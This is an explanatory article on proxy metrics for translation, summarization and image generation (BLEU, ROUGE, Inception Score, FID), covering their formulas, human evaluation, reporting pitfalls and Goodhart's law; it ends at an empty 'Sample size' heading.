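# Imperfect proxy metrics for hard-to-define qualities: BLEU, ROUGE, Inception Score and FID, and their lessons for interpretability

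## Why some qualities are scored by a stand-in number

A team building a machine translation system changes it almost daily, and after each change it has to decide whether the translations got better. People can judge this, but they are slow. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) reported that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, and that ratings of one version could not be reused to score the next. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) described the same bottleneck for programs that summarize text. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large US government-sponsored test of such programs, would take more than 3,000 hours.

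Researchers want good translations, good summaries or realistic pictures, but nobody can write down a formula for this *target quality*. They instead use a *proxy metric*, a number that a computer can calculate quickly and that stands in for the target quality. Most proxy metrics compare a system's output with a *reference*, meaning a human-made translation or summary, or a set of real images. This still takes a good deal of human work. Papineni, in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, notes that the effort shifts from expert judges to the professional translators who write the references. But the translators write them only once, and scoring each new system then takes seconds.

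Between 2002 and 2017 researchers introduced four proxy metrics that came into very wide use:

- BLEU (2002) scores machine translations by counting the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that they share with reference translations.
- ROUGE (2004) scores automatic summaries by how much of the wording of human-written summaries turns up in them.
- The Inception Score (2016) comes from Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, who wanted to compare image generators without hiring judges. It is high when an image-recognition network finds a clear object in each picture and many different objects across the set.
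- The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID (2017), measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed it because the Inception Score involves no comparison with real images.

Both image metrics, Inception Score and FID, came out of research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, while the first trains to fool the second.

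### How people judge the output

Papineni treats people's collective judgment as the gold standard and a metric as a predictor of it, with some prediction error. Any assessment of a metric therefore depends heavily on the human judgments, which researchers have collected in quite different ways.

Ratings are the simplest form of human evaluation. To check BLEU, Papineni and colleagues asked ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States to rate English translations of 50 Chinese sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each sentence had five translations, three from commercial systems and two from human translators. But ratings are hard to compare across evaluations. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), members of the same group and two colleagues from the research organization MITRE complained that committees change,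 criteria stay vague, and nobody knows whether a 4 on a five-point scale means the same as a 6 on a seven-point one.

As Lin describes it, judges scored a system's summary against one written by a human. They went through the human-written summary by sentence or smaller unit and estimated how much of each unit's content the system's summary covered. The score was the average of these estimates.

In pairwise choice, a judge picks one of two outputs instead of rating them on a scale. A ranking amounts to a set of these choices. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly campaigns set the standard in that field, relied on rankings before it moved to ratings on a continuous scale. For images, *GANalyze* (2019) describes a test in which workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a generated picture and a real one side by side for 1.6 seconds, then pressed a key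 to indicate the fake.

Translation researchers now mostly have people mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties, commonly five points for a major error and one for a minor one. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator also highlights errors, but then scores the whole segment (a sentence or paragraph) from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls these protocols the de facto gold standards of the WMT campaigns.

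The human judgments used to check translation metrics can also be flawed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that WMT's ESA annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment of each system's output. For the study, 13 professional translators reviewed a sample of the same English–Russian translations without time pressure. They took 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.66 errors on average, compared with the WMT annotators' 0.65. The translators used a new marking scheme, which could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, because another group that followed the ordinary ESA protocol and had to meet stricter language requirements still marked 3.34. The comparison covers only one language pair, but the 34-second judgments used to check metrics there apparently missed most of the errors.

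The usual method for images is to ask people whether each one is real or generated. Salimans and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers small images, half real and half generated, and the workers classified 78.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers scored over 95% on the same images. Results also changed drastically when the researchers told annotators about their mistakes, because the annotators then learned which flaws to look for. The 78.7% therefore depends on the workers and their instructions as well as on the generator.

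In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to standardize human testing of generated images. They thought noisy metrics and improvised human tests had made measuring progress "akin to hill-climbing on noise". In their timed version, each image appears for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The exposure gets shorter when the person keeps answering correctly and longer when they make a mistake, until it settles near the shortest time at which they can still tell real from fake. The untimed version shows 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit and reports the error rate, where 50% means people cannot tell the difference. With 30 evaluators who had passed a screening test, the timed version cost about $360 per model and the untimed one about $60.

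A survey, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), rates HYPE as more reliable than automatic metrics but rules it out for monitoring a model during training. That is slightly too strong, since Zhou and colleagues ran the untimed test at three points in one model's training and found that the error rate rose from 29.5% to 50.3%. Testing three checkpoints at $60 each is affordable, but testing three thousand would cost $180,000, so monitoring that often requires a proxy metric.

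### Why "quality" splits into parts

A good translation is at least accurate and fluent. Accuracy, which many papers call adequacy, is whether the meaning came across, and fluency is whether the result reads naturally. The two qualities diverged in the human ratings collected for the BLEU paper. English speakers, who judged readability alone, rated one human translator clearly above the other, who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Chinese speakers, who could read the source, gave ratings that did not separate the two translators. Papineni and colleagues took this to mean that the bilingual judges cared more about adequacy.

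Popov and colleagues had their translators score fluency and accuracy separately. Among eight sets of translations, the human one came first in fluency, with 87.1 out of 100, but third in accuracy, with 80.8, behind two machine systems from 2024. The human set and the best machine system both average 83.9, which hides a difference that would matter to someone choosing between them for a novel or for safety instructions. Researchers can also recover separate scores from existing annotations. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) sorts the errors that MQM annotators marked into adequacy and fluency classes and totals the penalties for each. A metric that returns only one number can't be split this way. It can track both qualities only if they rise and fall together, as the *Corpus-based* paper conceded about BLEU.

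Summaries divide further. Lin lists coherence, conciseness, grammaticality, readability and content.

The quality of generated images has two main parts, realism and variety. A generator that produced the same flawless face every time would do well in a real-or-fake test, at least until the judges noticed the repetition, but it would be nearly useless. GANs do drift toward this problem, and Heusel and colleagues describe "mode collapsing", in which a generator produces a few convincing prototypes and loses the variety of the real data.

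A metric that measures both realism and variety can disagree with a human test of realism alone. Zhou and colleagues compared faces drawn from one generator, StyleGAN, with and without truncation. Truncation keeps the generator close to its most typical outputs, so the faces tend to look better but vary less. People misjudged 27.6% of images in the test with truncation and 19.0% in the one without, so truncation made the faces more convincing. But FID, for which lower is better, was worse with truncation, at 13.8 compared with 4.4 without it. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that FID tracks human judgment poorly. Part of the reason for the disagreement, though, is presumably that FID worsens when variety shrinks, which a person looking at one face at a time has little chance to notice. Lost variety is unlikely to explain all of it, because an automatic measure meant to capture realism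 alone was also slightly worse with truncation.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a metric tracks human judgment, researchers score the same outputs both ways and calculate a correlation. Suppose four translation systems get these results:

| System | Metric score | Average human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 4 |

The metric scores average 25 and the ratings average 3. For each system, we multiply the score's difference from its average by the rating's difference from its average. System A gives (−15) × (−1) = 15, B and C give 0, and D gives 15 × 1 = 15, for a total of 30. To remove the units, we add up the squared differences on each scale, multiply the two sums, and divide 30 by the square root of that product, √(500 × 2), or about 31.6. The resulting correlation is 0.95. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a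 rising straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that they lie on a falling line. The ideal for FID is −1 because lower FID scores are better.

Suppose people had rated B at 4 and C at 2. The correlation would drop to 0.45. The metric would still separate the worst system from the best, but a team that used it to choose between B and C would pick the worse one.

In this example each point is a whole system, so the figure expresses *system-level agreement*, which is how well the metric matches human judgment of systems by their average score. *Segment-level agreement* is how well it matches human judgment of single outputs, such as one sentence or one summary, and it can be much worse. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, a system loses points for writing "East Asian economy", a perfectly good phrase, because all the references read "economy of East Asia". They argued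 that such accidents cancel out over a large test set because they affect all systems equally. Across their five sets of translations, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings of the English speakers and at 0.96 with those of the Chinese speakers. However, five points are few, and two of them were human translators who scored far above the machines on BLEU, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Segment-level agreement hardly applies to the Inception Score and FID, since both describe sets of images.

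### When the metric becomes the goal

A correlation measured on existing systems may not hold once people start working to raise the metric. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in work on monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea in 1996.

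Goodhart's law describes a tendency rather than a strict law. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. We therefore need evidence to tell whether it applies to a given metric.

When it does happen, the result is *decoupling*, in which the metric keeps improving while the target quality stalls, falls or improves much less. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the metric further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms that goal.

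### Three faults that call for different remedies

People who call a metric bad may mean that it is noisy, that it measures the wrong thing, or that it worked until somebody tuned systems to score well on it.

Noise is scatter around the right answer. Papineni and colleagues split their 500-sentence test into 20 blocks of 25 sentences. Two of the machine systems had average BLEU scores of 0.081 and 0.090, but each system's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.020 across blocks. The weaker system could easily have scored higher on any single block, though the difference over all 20 was statistically significant. Testing on more sentences reduces this noise.

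Larger test sets don't help when a metric measures something other than the target quality. Papineni notes that a translation that shares no words with the references gets a BLEU score of 0, however fluent it is. BLEU measures closeness to particular wordings, which only partly overlaps with translation quality, and testing on ten thousand sentences would only measure that closeness more precisely. Fixing this requires more varied references or a different metric.

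A metric can also pass its checks and fail later, once people optimize systems against it. Salimans and colleagues tested generators that had not been trained on the Inception Score, and the score was informative for their images. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 1%, annotators' accuracy at spotting fakes fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. But they warned that optimizing the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images that exploit quirks of the recognition network and need not look realistic to a person. The formula is the same but the images come from a different source, so a correlation with human judgment measured before tuning can't rule out this problem. People have to judge the tuned systems again. A larger test set reduces noise but doesn't correct this fault, so a team that mistakes the fault for noise and enlarges its test set will become more confident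 in a wrong answer.

Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, also needs stand-in numbers because nobody can write down a formula for real understanding of a model. One added difficulty is that people usually cannot tell by looking whether an explanation of a model matches what the model computes, whereas they can often recognize a clumsy translation or a fake face.

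## Calculating BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE both count the words and phrases (n-grams) that a system's output shares with a human-written reference, but they divide that count by different totals. BLEU divides by the number of n-grams in the output, which gives *precision*, the share of the output that matches the reference. ROUGE, as Lin first used it, divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, which gives *recall*, the share of the reference that appears in the output. Bad text can score well on either measure alone, and most of the other parts of the formulas are meant to prevent that.

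### BLEU

A system could get high precision by producing only words that are almost certain to be in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a translation that repeats the word "the" seven times. One reference reads "The cat is on the mat" and another "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by *clipping* each word's count to the highest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

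Clipping doesn't account for word order. Reversing "the cat sat on the mat" gives "mat the on sat cat the", and all six words still match. BLEU therefore also calculates clipped precision for runs of two, three and four words, and none of the five word pairs in the reversed sentence matches. Longer runs also separate good translations from bad ones more sharply. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, a good translation of a Chinese sentence matched its references on 17 of 18 words and a poor one on 8 of 14. The good translation matched on 10 of 17 word pairs and the poor one on 1 of 13.

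BLEU combines the four precisions in a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the fourth root. Precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. In a geometric mean, doubling any one of the four precisions raises the score by 19%. However, the score is 0 if any of them is 0, which Papineni and colleagues expected to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. They stopped at four words because that agreed best with their English-speaking judges, though stopping at three or five worked about as well.

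Very short outputs could still score well. The two-word translation "of the" has perfect precision for words and word pairs against three references of 16 to 18 words. BLEU therefore multiplies the precision score by a *brevity penalty* (BP), which Papineni compares to a cheating detector. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

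An output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Overlong outputs need no separate penalty because the extra words already lower precision. When a sentence has several references, r is the length closest to that of the output. BLEU adds up c and r over the whole test set before comparing them, because penalizing each sentence separately would harshly punish small length differences in short sentences.

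Writing p₁ to p₄ for the clipped precisions, the full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100. Even a human translator rarely gets the maximum score, because that requires matching a reference almost word for word.

The brevity penalty can be mild. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and a system outputs only "sat on the mat", every n-gram matches and the penalty is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The fragment scores 60.7 out of 100 even though it omits the subject.

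Papineni and colleagues rejected recall, which would seem a more direct way to catch missing content, because BLEU was meant to work with several references that might use different words. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the clumsy translation "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than the perfect translation "I always do".

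### ROUGE

In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Lin and Hovy (2003) first ran IBM's BLEU program unchanged on summaries from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), with promising results. They still switched to recall, mainly because the human scores they wanted to predict were also a kind of recall, measuring how much of a human-written summary the system had covered.

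DUC fixed the length of summaries at 100 words for a single document and between 50 and 400 words for a set of documents, so a system could not raise its recall by writing more. Lin and Hovy compared each summary with only one human-written summary, so a system also could not gain by piling up synonyms from different references. A brevity penalty made less sense than in translation, because a shorter summary with the same content is a better summary. Lin and Hovy argued that it deserved a bonus, but they left the bonus out of their experiments.

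They had a related objection to BLEU's emphasis on long n-grams. If the reference contains "United States of America", a summary that uses the full name gets more credit than one that says "United States", though people would normally prefer the shorter form in a summary.

The simplest version of Lin's metric is ROUGE-N:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. When there are several references, Lin scores the summary against each one and keeps the highest score. BLEU is more permissive because it combines a translation's matches from different references.

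ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin illustrates it with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them equal scores despite their opposite meanings. The LCS is three words for the first output ("police", "the", "gunman") and two for the second, so ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.5.

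For a reference of m words and an output of n words, ROUGE-L calculates both recall and precision and combines them:

R = LCS ÷ m, P = LCS ÷ n, F = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 the two count equally, and the result is called F1. For DUC, Lin made β so large that only recall mattered. Grusky (2023) notes in *Rogue Scores* that F1 on full-length summaries has since become the standard. Without a fixed length limit, a system could raise its recall by copying more of the article.

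For a summary of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the output and pools the matching words. The software therefore needs the sentence boundaries.

ROUGE-L counts only one common subsequence and ignores any other matches. The output "the gunman police killed" shares two word pairs with the reference, "the gunman" and "police killed", but ROUGE-L counts only one of them, so the output scores 0.5, the same as "the gunman kill police". Lin's package includes variants that address this, such as ROUGE-S, which counts all pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are.

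### One example scored both ways

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". One system outputs "the cat never sat on the mat", which has the opposite meaning. Another outputs "a cat was sitting on the mat", which is a fair paraphrase.

| | "the cat never sat on the mat" | "a cat was sitting on the mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words (p₁) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching two-word runs (p₂) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
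| Matching three-word runs (p₃) | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching four-word runs (p₄) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| **BLEU** | **48.9** | **0** |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Longest common subsequence | 6 words | 4 words |
| ROUGE-L recall | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.92** | **0.62** |

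For the negated sentence, the four precisions multiply to 0.057, and the fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.489. Only the n-grams that contain "never" fail to match. The paraphrase shares seven n-grams with the reference, but the longest is "on the mat". Its BLEU score is 0 because it has no four-word match.

ROUGE-L penalizes the paraphrase less because it keeps "cat", "on", "the" and "mat" in the right order. It still scores the negated sentence much higher. Under the recall-only setting that Lin used for DUC, the negated sentence would get a perfect score. Neither formula gives "never" more weight than "a" or "was".

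Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets rather than for single sentences like these. BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before it divides, so one sentence without a four-word match does not reduce the whole score to zero. If the two outputs above made up a test set, the pooled precisions would be 10/14, 6/12, 3/10 and 1/8. BLEU would then be 34.0, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 24.5. The pooled score is higher because it gives the paraphrase some credit for its shorter matches. The effects of unlucky wordings also partly cancel out across a large test set, but less so if one system tends to paraphrase more freely than another, because the freer system loses points throughout.

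### Choices that move a BLEU score

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) points out that BLEU is a family of metrics whose values depend on several settings.

BLEU scores also depend on the number of references. Suppose we add "the cat was sitting on the mat" to the example as a second reference. The paraphrase now differs from a reference by one word, and its score rises from 0 to 80.9. The negated sentence gains no new matches and stays at 48.9, so the extra reference reverses their ranking. The effect is smaller on real test sets but still large. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 25.7 with two references and 34.7 with four. Post scored an English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. A score of 35 on one test set may therefore reflect worse translation than a score of 25 on another.

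Another is *tokenization*, the way software splits text into words and punctuation marks. If one researcher splits "rich-text" into two words and another does not, their references contain different n-grams. Post scored one system's output in 12 translation directions, preparing the output and references in several common ways. The scores for the same translations differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, from 31.2 to 33.0 for German to English. Post notes that such differences are often larger than the gains papers report for new methods. Ignoring capitalization also adds about a point in some directions.

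Some preparation steps inflate scores more. Older translation systems often replaced rare words with a single placeholder. When Post simulated a researcher mistakenly making the same replacement in the references, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4, because placeholders match each other even when they stand for different words. Post's own research code once processed the references incorrectly, which shifted scores by half a point.

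Readers often can't work out which settings a paper used. Post looked at seven influential translation papers and could not clearly determine the settings for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The name of a test set can also be ambiguous. The English–German set from WMT 2014 has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004, and many papers do not specify which they used.

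Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a free program that handles the references so that researchers don't process them themselves. The researcher gives it untokenized output. The program downloads the standard test set, tokenizes the output and the references in the same way, and prints the score with a short *signature*. The signature lists the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokenization, the smoothing rule and the software version. Two scores with the same signature are comparable. Some languages need their own tokenization. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020) explains that sacreBLEU splits Japanese with a program called MeCab, and that scores stay comparable because everyone who uses sacreBLEU gets the same splits.

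SacreBLEU only helps if people use it and print the signature. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that signatures were often missing and that some papers, even in 2020, copied BLEU scores from earlier work without using sacreBLEU. When the reviewers normalized and split the output of strong 2020 systems in another common way, BLEU rose by several points. SacreBLEU has nevertheless become the norm for published scores, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025).

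*Smoothing* matters when researchers use BLEU on single sentences, where a zero count is common. A smoothing rule replaces the zero with something small. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven such rules. Applying three of them to the paraphrase, which scores 0 without smoothing, gives quite different results:

- Replacing the zero with 0.1 of a match gives 17.6.
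- Counting the first zero as half a match, as a widely used official scoring script does, gives 26.3.
- Adding one to both the matches and the totals for runs of two or more words gives 35.7. This rule comes from Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*.

The paraphrase doesn't score above the negated sentence under any of these rules. The negated sentence stays at 48.9 under the first two and rises to 59.2 under the add-one rule. On a whole test set, the choice of rule normally doesn't affect BLEU, because at least one sentence will contain a four-word match, so there is no zero to replace.

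Very short texts cause a related problem. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examined code that researchers often use to decide whether a language model answered a question correctly. Its BLEU function returns 0 if either the model's answer or the reference answer has fewer than four words, and its ROUGE-2 function returns 0 if either has fewer than two. A correct one-word answer, such as a name, therefore scores 0 on both even when it matches the reference exactly.

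### Choices that move a ROUGE score

ROUGE has even more settings, including *stemming*, which removes word endings so that "killed" and "kill" count as the same word. In Lin's example, stemming makes "police kill the gunman" identical to the reference and raises its ROUGE-L score from 0.75 to 1. It would not raise our paraphrase's score, because a stemmer turns "sitting" into "sit" but leaves "sat" unchanged.

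To measure these effects, Grusky scored the same summaries in different ways. The summaries came from Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article, applied to a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. The table gives the change from an F1 score without stemming, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of".

| Change in scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
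|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove stop words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Split sentences at every period | none | none | −3.44 |
| Do not split sentences at all | none | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *For comparison: average gap among the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone shifts ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap among the leading models. Grusky suspects that about half of all published scores use stemming. A reader who compares one paper's stemmed score with another's unstemmed score could easily misjudge which model is better. The test covers one baseline on one English data set, so the exact figures will differ elsewhere.

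Few papers give enough information to rule out such mix-ups. Of the 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores that Grusky reviewed, 5% listed their settings. About 20% met a basic standard of reproducibility, meaning the paper or its code gave enough detail to repeat the scoring. Grusky compares this figure with the 39% of psychology studies that replicated in a well-known project, but the comparison is difficult because the psychologists reran the experiments, while Grusky checked whether the scoring instructions were available.

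### Errors in ROUGE software

Even researchers who choose and report their settings carefully may get a wrong score from faulty software. Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is awkward to use, and other programmers have written many substitutes. Grusky tested 17 packages on about 13,000 summaries and compared their scores with the original program's. Only one package reproduced the original scores, and its distributors ship it alongside an incorrect package of the same name.

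Some of the errors are easy to trace:

- A Microsoft package, popular for scoring image captions, sets β to 1.2 instead of 1 in ROUGE-L. Its version history suggests that a programmer confused two settings of the original program. In Grusky's test this weighting added 1.21 points.
- A Google package stems words incorrectly and does not fix the random seed when it resamples the scores, so the same summaries can get slightly different results on each run.
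- A package called files2rouge introduced stemming in 2019 and turned it on by default in 2020. The developers of BART, a well-known language model, appear to have scored it before the default changed, so anyone who repeats their evaluation with a newer version will get different numbers.

In Grusky's review, 755 papers cite a package with errors. Grusky estimates that over 2,000 used one, assuming that papers that name no software use faulty packages at the same rate as the rest. This assumption is plausible but hard to check. The test counts any departure from the original program as an error, however small. One common package always applies stemming, so it is wrong on 28% to 56% of summaries if the researcher wanted no stemming, but on none if the researcher wanted it. Comparisons between papers that used the same faulty package may still be sound, since their scores share the same bias.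 The serious risk is comparing scores from different packages, and 65% of the papers do not name the package they used.

The Lead-3 baseline uses the first three sentences of each article as its summary. To show how far the problem can go, Grusky rescored the same summaries with a popular but faulty package and a carefully chosen configuration. Their ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.34 to 73.89, while the best trained model in the comparison had 47.78.

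## Calculating the Inception Score and FID

To calculate the Inception Score or FID, a program first passes each picture through an image-recognition network, usually Inception v3, and then works from the network's output instead of the pixels. A program can score a translation by counting shared words, but two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, may differ in nearly every pixel. Inception v3 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as airliner, fox squirrel and milk can. For any picture, it returns a probability for each class.

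### The Inception Score

When a picture contains a clear object, the network puts most of its probability on one class. When the set of pictures is varied, the average of all the predictions spreads over many classes. When the pictures are both clear and varied, each prediction differs a lot from the average.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures this difference. For each class, we divide the picture's probability by the class's share of the overall mix and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the picture's own probabilities. It is 0 if the prediction equals the mix, and it grows as the two move apart. Writing p for one picture's prediction and q for the overall mix:

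KL(p, q) = sum over classes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Inception Score = exp(average KL divergence over all pictures)

The exponential only makes the values easier to compare. Suppose that the world contains just two classes, cats and dogs:

| Generator | Predictions (cat, dog) | Overall mix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, varied cats and dogs | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| One sharp cat and one sharp dog, repeated | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
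| Less clear cats and dogs | (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.44 |
| Blurs that could be either | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Sharp, varied cats only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

For the first generator, every picture has a KL divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or ln 2, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. The second generator produces only two different pictures and gets the same score, because the network's prediction for a repeated cat is as confident as for a new one. The score therefore measures variety between classes but not within them.

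With 1,000 classes, the score runs from 1 to 1,000. It is roughly the number of classes that the generator draws clearly and about equally often.

### Faults of the Inception Score

The Inception Score formula doesn't use real images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example in which a generator scores higher than the real data despite producing unrealistic output. The real data are numbers from two overlapping classes, one centered on −1 and the other on 1. The best possible classifier assigns a number to a class with more confidence the further the number is from zero. A generator that outputs only enormous positive and negative numbers therefore gets the maximum score of 2. The real data score lower because many of the numbers fall where the classes overlap.

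Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, trained eight generators on photographs of bedrooms. Real bedroom photographs had an Inception Score of 2.36, and all eight generators scored higher, including the one with by far the worst FID, 293.

The Mode Score, an early variant of the Inception Score, was meant to bring in real data by adding the class mix of the training images to the formula. But *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) proves that the two scores are equivalent, because the terms for the training images cancel out.

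The bedroom result also reflects a mismatch of classes, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes are poorly suited to sorting bedrooms. Barratt and Sharma found the same problem with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that researchers often use with the Inception Score. The network's ten most common predictions for it included "milk can", although CIFAR-10 has no such class. They also measured how uncertain the predictions were, on a scale from 0 to about 10 bits. The average was 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.7 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.5 for random noise, which puts real CIFAR-10 photographs closer to noise than to ImageNet on this measure. Barratt and Sharma recommend using the score only for generators trained on ImageNet, or retraining the network on the data set being used.

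The score also depends on details unrelated to the pictures, such as which copy of Inception v3 is used. Two copies from different software libraries classify ImageNet almost equally well, with 77.2% and 77.7% accuracy, but they produced Inception Scores of 9.7 and 10.9 for the same CIFAR-10 photographs. That gap is large enough to account for many published improvements.

The Inception Score also depends on how the pictures are grouped. Researchers usually split 50,000 pictures into ten groups and average the groups' scores, which leaves about five pictures per ImageNet class in each group. Grouping may help explain why reported scores for real ImageNet validation photographs differ so much. Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 of them at about 64, while *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 232. If Barratt and Sharma's photographs were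 sorted by class, each group would have contained only about 100 classes, which would have capped its score at around 100. They suggest calculating the class mix over the whole set and dropping the exponential, so that grouping no longer affects the result.

Finally, the score is easy to inflate. A generator that replays training photographs would score very well. Barratt and Sharma also made small changes to a GAN's pictures to make the network as certain as possible about each one. The pictures looked no more natural, but their score rose to 900, at a time when published scores were around 10. Pictures that started as random noise reached 986. This confirms the warning by Salimans and colleagues about optimizing the score directly, though Barratt and Sharma accept that the score tracks human judgment for much of its normal use.

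### FID

FID compares generated pictures with real ones without using the class predictions. Heusel and colleagues used the output of the last pooling layer, just before the network assigns classes. This layer outputs 2,048 numbers, or *features*, for each picture. A network used this way is called a *feature extractor*.

Heusel and colleagues extracted the features of all the training images and of 50,000 generated ones. They summarized each set by its mean and its *covariance matrix*, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. In principle, two sets match only if infinitely many such averages agree, but they stopped at these two for practical reasons. The mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, so the method amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each set. FID is the squared Fréchet distance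 between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^(1/2))

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images, and mᵣ and Cᵣ are those of the real ones. The first term adds up the squared differences between the means. The second is 0 when the covariances are equal. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.)

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to (m − mᵣ)² + (s − sᵣ)², where s is the standard deviation, or spread. Suppose that the real data have mean 0 and spread 1:

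| Generator | Mean | Spread | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Too varied | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Not varied enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outputs only +1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three generators have different faults but the same FID, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone what to fix. The last one gets a perfect score because its mean and spread are exactly right, even though it never produces anything near 0, where real data are most common.

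*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) demonstrated the same effect with pictures. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of real ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real photographs scored 58.6. The comparison favors the noise because Chen fitted it to the statistics that FID compares, and both scores are high because the sets are small. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but the test shows that a good FID does not guarantee recognizable pictures.

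### Sample size

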